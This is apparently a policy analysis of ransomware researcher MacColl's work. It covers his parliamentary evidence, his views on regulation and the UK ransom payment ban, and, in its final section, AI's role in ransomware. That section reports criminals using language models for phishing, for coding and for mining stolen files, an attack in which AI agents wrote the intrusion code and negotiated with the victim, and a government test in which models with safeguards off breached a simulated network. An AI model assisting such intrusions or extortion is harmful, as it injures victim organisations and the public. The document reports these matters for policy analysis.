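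Other studies focus on when to act. *The Ransomware Playbook and How to Disrupt It* (Smeets, 2025) divides a ransomware group's work into 11 stages and reviews what governments have achieved against such groups. INTERPOL's *Counter Ransomware Interventions 2024* (2024), from a study for the Counter Ransomware Initiative, also considers the best point in an attack for each kind of intervention. These studies can help officials choose an operation, while the framework by Smeets, MacColl and colleagues is more useful for judging one afterwards.

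### Interviews and counts

Researchers need incident counts, rather than interviews with 20 victims, to tell whether ransomware is increasing. NCC Group, for example, recorded 749 incidents worldwide for May 2026, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *NCC Group Report Shows Persistent High Ransomware Activity and Rising Hybrid Threat* (2026).

Counts of ransomware victims often come from leak sites, where criminals publish the names. TheGentlemen listed 19 UK victims between February and November 2026, ranging from state primary schools to a company with revenue of about £325 million. But BushidoToken cautions that leak sites leave out victims who settle quietly and can include unverified claims. If more victims refused to pay, criminals might name more of them, and the count could rise without any increase in attacks.

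Ransom payment totals leave out some of the harm ransomware causes. A council that refuses to pay adds nothing to the total, even if its residents go without services for months. For victims who do pay, the ransom may be much smaller than their other financial costs, and neither figure includes psychological harm, such as an IT manager's breakdown.

These gaps affect how governments judge their operations. Suppose police pressure led a group to stop locking hospitals' systems and only steal their data. Patients would probably suffer less, judging by MacColl's first victim paper, but the number of attacks might stay the same.

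## Evidence to Parliament and public commentary, including on AI

MacColl told The Security Circle that he had given evidence to parliamentary inquiries on ransomware three or four times. Two of those appearances were before the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, a committee of MPs and peers, in April 2023 and March 2025. Many of his later press comments develop points he first made there.

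### The 2023 ransomware inquiry

The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy began its ransomware inquiry in October 2022 and heard from MacColl on 24 April 2023, at a session on the international side of ransomware. He appeared with Emily Taylor of Oxford Information Labs, Aidan Larkin of Asset Reality and John Carlin, a former acting US deputy attorney general. The chair, Margaret Beckett, asked whether governments should treat ransomware mainly as a crime or as a threat to national security. The witnesses thought it was both, according to the committee's *Oral evidence* (2023).

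MacColl argued that victims experience ransomware as a crime, but that many attacks together, even on small businesses, harm society enough to threaten national security. He also favoured calling it a national security threat because he thought it would not get the priority or money it needed if politicians and security officials saw it purely as crime. His research on victims found that cumulative harm, on which the first argument depends, was the hardest kind to demonstrate. The second argument is a judgement about how government sets its priorities.

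MacColl said the NCSC and the National Crime Agency already took ransomware seriously, but he doubted that the rest of government and the intelligence agencies did. They concentrated on hostile states and terrorism, and he thought they were not comfortable dealing with cybercrime. The National Cyber Force had just announced that it had disrupted ransomware criminals, but he did not think the UK was doing this nearly as often as the US. He acknowledged that the UK might talk less about its successes.

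He and Carlin disagreed about whether the problem was getting better. Carlin credited new American tactics, such as seizing ransoms and stealing decryption keys, with a fall in attacks and payments in 2022. MacColl replied that this might be "a little optimistic". NCC Group had counted more victims on leak sites in March 2023 than in any previous month, and people in the industry told him they were as busy as they had been before the fall. Carlin then agreed that the trend was starting to rise again.

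MacColl thought police operations often achieved their immediate aims, but he was less sure the overall strategy was working. He thought arrests would always have a limited effect while many of the criminals lived in Russia. He preferred long-term infiltration, because criminals who do business together need some trust, which breaks down once they suspect the police are inside the group. He also considered lower ransom income a success, even if attacks stayed at the same level. He returned to this problem in later work with Smeets on measuring government action.

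The committee also asked about the Counter Ransomware Initiative, where MacColl now represents RUSI. He said it was too early to tell whether it would become more than a "talking shop", though he saw some value in talking to countries such as Brazil and India, which have historically distrusted British and American intelligence.

The session ran out of time, and Beckett said the committee would write to the witnesses with more questions, particularly about sanctions. According to RUSI, MacColl gave oral and written evidence between April and May 2023, so the written evidence may include his answers.

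### What the committee's report took up

The committee published *A hostage to fortune* on 13 December 2023. The report warned of a high risk that the country would face a "catastrophic ransomware attack at any moment" (quoted in The Record, *UK government’s ransomware failings leave country ‘exposed and unprepared’*). It also urged the government to make ransomware "a more pressing political priority" (NCC Group, *News reaction*, 2023). MacColl had made a similar argument in April.

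RUSI says the report draws extensively on its research and mentions MacColl's evidence. But NCC Group, whose chief technology officer also testified, announced that the committee had adopted the company's recommendations. Several witnesses had pressed for similar measures, so it is hard to say how much of the report came from any one of them.

MacColl called the report one of the clearest accounts so far of the challenges ransomware posed. He thought its criticism of the government was justified, but pointed out that other countries had also struggled to change the incentives for Russian groups. He wanted ministers to talk more candidly with the public about ransomware, including the government's role, according to RUSI's *UK at High Risk of Catastrophic Ransomware Attack, Government Ill-Prepared* (2023). After the government formally responded, the committee accused it of an "ostrich strategy".

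When MacColl returned on 3 March 2025, a member asked him to rate the government's progress. He praised the police, especially for the LockBit operation, but said there had been no significant new policy until the Home Office began consulting on ransom payments and reporting. Arrests and takedowns had helped break up large groups, and he thought the lone criminals who remained might be more willing to attack hospitals and schools, according to the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy's *Oral evidence* (2025).

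### Regulation and software vendors

MacColl has argued since at least 2023 that the UK relies too much on companies choosing to protect themselves. "We’ve tried so many market-based approaches now and they are not working," he told the Financial Times that April, as quoted in RUSI's *The UK will need more than words in this cyber war* (2023). He suggested the government find a way to require a minimum level of security at the lowest possible cost. He also thought the government's definition of critical national infrastructure was too simple for modern supply chains, in which a little-known supplier can be essential.

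According to RUSI's *Pro-Russia hackers declare war on Britain*, he later told The Observer that the NCSC's guidance was extremely good but organisations were not following it, and that the UK had fallen behind the EU on regulation. In February 2026 he and his RUSI colleague Joseph Jarnecki published *Rebooting the UK's Cyber Strategy*. They warned that voluntary guidance, fragmented accountability and weak enforcement left organisations dangerously exposed, according to RUSI's *UK economic growth on ‘shaky ground’ without cyber resilience* (2026).

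On The Security Circle he put much of the responsibility on software vendors, since their customers depend on how they build their products. He said the industry had accepted the idea of making software secure from the start but faced no real penalty for failing to do so. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act makes vendors liable to some extent, though he was unsure what effect it would have. He most wanted the US to hold vendors to a higher standard, and probably make them liable, because many of the largest companies are based there.

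MacColl's evidence that the market has failed is fairly strong. He pointed to 25 years of software development in which the more secure vendors had not beaten their competitors. He also said he had learned from interviewing ransomware victims that boards rarely pay for better security until they "get punched in the face". His insurance studies support this view, since insurers tightened their requirements only after ransomware claims became expensive. Financial pressure can therefore work, but few UK businesses had a dedicated cyber insurance policy. By March 2025 cover was easier to get again, and he warned the committee that some buyers might treat insurance as a substitute for security.

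He has offered less evidence that regulation would do better. The EU rules he admires are too new to judge, and he accepts that many governments see this kind of intervention as bad for technology companies and growth. He responds in RUSI's *UK government must get its hands dirty on security, report says* (2026) that growth without cyber resilience "is built on shaky ground". The Jaguar Land Rover stoppage is a good example.

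### Policing and support for victims

MacColl told the committee in 2025 that the debate concentrated too much on what victims should do and too little on the government's duty to pursue the criminals. He said most victims could not call on the NCSC or the police to remove an intruder from their network or help them recover. He wanted more money for operations to disrupt the criminals, for sanctions and for publicly identifying those responsible, and recommended Australia's joint unit of police and intelligence officers as a model.

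He explained the strain on police in more detail on The Security Circle. Police must disrupt Russian-speaking groups abroad while also investigating young English-speaking hackers at home, such as those in Scattered Spider. He thought money mattered less to these hackers than to Russian groups, and that many also wanted to impress their peers. He thought British sentences were too light for crimes that cause enormous damage, but he did not want to imprison neurodivergent 17-year-olds for 20 years. He wanted more money for fighting cybercrime, without taking it from work on hostile states.

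He also supported compulsory reporting of both attacks and ransom payments. He told the committee that it should apply to every organisation, because a size threshold would leave businesses unsure whether the rules covered them. Reporting payments might also make some victims reconsider paying, since the public could find out that they had paid unnecessarily. But he warned that without more staff, the authorities would collect a lot of data they could not use, and that victims needed to get something in return for reporting.

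### Russia and China

In November 2024 MacColl criticised a minister for suggesting that Russia could "turn the lights off for millions" with a cyber attack. He said the claim was "not grounded in reality" and probably reflected a misunderstanding of what offensive cyber operations can do. He also thought it helped Russia, whose intelligence services want to cause panic (RUSI, *UK minister criticized over ‘hyperbolic’ speech on Russia’s cyber capabilities*, 2024). He wanted the government to give calm, clear guidance.

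He had drawn a similar lesson from the war in Ukraine. He told the New Statesman that cyber operations have real effects but are "not a decisive capability", because they are hard to use and take a lot of planning and resources. The quotation appears in RUSI's *Why Ukraine has stayed online*.

MacColl thinks Russia and China are dangerous. He told the 2023 inquiry that Russian intelligence had used ransomware in Ukraine and Poland to disrupt organisations while hiding its involvement. He had seen estimates that between 50% and 75% of ransomware attacks came from Russia or had its tacit support, though he called all such figures imperfect. He told The Observer he would assume that China was trying to get into systems important to UK national security, or had already done so, but he did not cite a particular intrusion.

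MacColl can be dramatic about ransomware himself. On The Security Circle, he compared the 2024 attack that disrupted London hospitals to a Russian gang walking in with guns and demanding a ransom for the computers. But that attack had already disrupted thousands of appointments, whereas the minister was describing something MacColl thought Russia could not do.

### The targeted payment ban

The government argues that if a targeted ban stops hospitals, councils, schools and infrastructure providers from paying ransoms, criminals seeking money will gain nothing by attacking them and should choose other targets.

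MacColl told The Times in July 2025 that the plan showed the government was taking ransomware more seriously, but he remained "sceptical" that it would make the UK a less attractive target, according to RUSI's *Businesses banned from paying hackers’ ransoms to target cybercrime* (2025). He had explained to the committee in March that criminals scan the internet for weak systems and buy stolen passwords, so they often do not set out to attack a particular organisation. He did not expect a limited ban in one country to change how most of them work.

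Criminals still have choices to make after a network has been hacked. His insurance research found that sellers of access to hacked networks usually advertise the victim's country and industry, so buyers could pass over a British hospital if they believed it would never pay. They would need to know about the ban and recognise which victims it covers. A hospital is easy to recognise, but a private company that supplies part of the power network is much harder.

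Some evidence supports MacColl. He said on The Security Circle that UK public bodies already could not pay ransoms, but criminals kept attacking them, and Hackney Council was still recovering from a 2020 attack. Kelly Butler of the insurance broker Marsh told the committee in 2025 that the share of victims in its claims data who paid had fallen from 68% in 2019 to 23% in 2024, while ransomware "continues to boom". If attacks cost little enough, criminals may need only a few victims to pay. But neither example is a proper test of the ban. At least one educational institution in MacColl's own study had paid, and a well-publicised law might deter criminals more than existing policy does.

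In March 2025 he told the committee that public bodies should not pay taxpayers' money to criminals. He treated this argument for part of the ban as separate from the question of whether a ban would deter attacks. He suggested that the government might treat privately owned infrastructure separately, because companies with headquarters abroad could pay from a country where payment was legal. He also expected some victims to look for ways around the ban unless breaking it was a crime.

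MacColl told The Times that it would probably take a full ban to get criminals' attention, but he did not recommend one. His 2023 insurance paper had opposed such a ban, and in 2025 he told the committee that he disliked the instinct to "re-victimise the victims" by limiting how they could recover.

The government confirmed on 3 December 2026 that it will ban ransom payments by the public sector and critical national infrastructure providers, and spend £90 million to help small and medium-sized businesses defend themselves and respond to attacks (Cabinet Office, *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware*, 2026). It will notify the infrastructure companies covered by the ban but, for security reasons, will not publish a full list of them. The government gave no answer when a reporter asked why the ban would deter criminals who did not know whom it covered (Alexander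 Martin, *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*, 2026).

The reporting rules are weaker than MacColl wanted. Medium and large organisations will have to report an attack within 72 hours and send a further report after 28 days, but small ones will be exempt. The announcement also did not mention an earlier proposal to make other victims notify officials before paying. Under the new plan, they need only disclose a payment afterwards. MacColl had told the committee he would welcome anything that made victims more deliberate about paying, and advance notice would have forced them to pause.

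As of 5 December 2026 the government had not published its National Cyber Action Plan, which was due the following week, and the ban still needed to become law through the National Security Bill. MacColl does not appear to have responded publicly to the announcement.

### AI

MacColl first made more than a passing remark about AI on The Security Circle, though he still spoke about it only briefly. He probably recorded the episode in September 2025, because Jaguar Land Rover's production was stopped at the time and two suspected hackers were charged that day. He complained that core cyber security research was very hard to fund because funders cared only about AI. He expected the "bubble" to burst to some extent, but did not say when. He was sure AI would eventually help organisations with basic defences, but did not think it could do so yet.

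He set out a fuller view in August 2026 in *Beyond the Hype*, a RUSI article written with Will Lyne. They argued that AI was making ransomware more efficient without transforming it. Modern ransomware had grown in the late 2010s mainly through changes in business practice, such as attacking organisations instead of individuals, dividing the work among specialists and taking payment in cryptocurrency. Much of the technology was already nearly a decade old by then.

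They did not expect a sharp rise in victims even if AI tools such as Anthropic's Mythos found many new software flaws, because criminals already had more potential victims than they needed. The Cl0p group, for example, seemed to struggle to handle more than a thousand victims after stealing data relating to them through a flaw in the file-transfer software MOVEit. In leaked chats, members of another group, BlackBasta, discussed using ChatGPT for routine jobs such as writing phishing messages and fixing code.

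MacColl and Lyne thought AI might first change how criminals use stolen data. Groups often take whole databases that they lack the time, knowledge or English to read. One group, FulcrumSec, had used a language model to search a victim's files for material to use in negotiations. In March 2026 criminals opened Leak Bazaar, a marketplace for data stolen in ransomware attacks. This would be a change from MacColl's earlier finding that ransomware groups were not systematically using stolen personal data for fraud. Data once too much trouble to sort could become valuable years after the theft. The police found that LockBit had kept its victims' data even when they paid.

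Other accounts emphasize automation more. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that a single hacker used AI agents in the JadePuffer attack to write the code for breaking in, steal data and negotiate with the victim. MacColl and Lyne replied that a person had still chosen the targets, built the infrastructure and overseen each stage. Both descriptions can be true, but one person doing the work of several already changes the cost of an attack substantially.

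AI has also become much better at hacking since they wrote. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. The two OpenAI models broke into a hardened simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The network had no active defenders, the models' safeguards were off and a setup error gave the models extra initial access. The NCSC still called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. A month earlier its chief warned that AI-powered malware was highly likely to feature in ransomware attacks on UK critical infrastructure by 2028 (Poireault, 2026, *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*).

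Despite this, MacColl and Lyne's argument partly holds, because criminals who can already break into plenty of companies gain little from a better way to do so. But the MOVEit example is less reassuring than they suggest, because Cl0p apparently had too few people to deal with all its victims, and AI agents that can read stolen files and negotiate would reduce that problem. MacColl and Lyne accepted that AI might ease such limits on ransomware groups, but saw little evidence in August that it was doing so.
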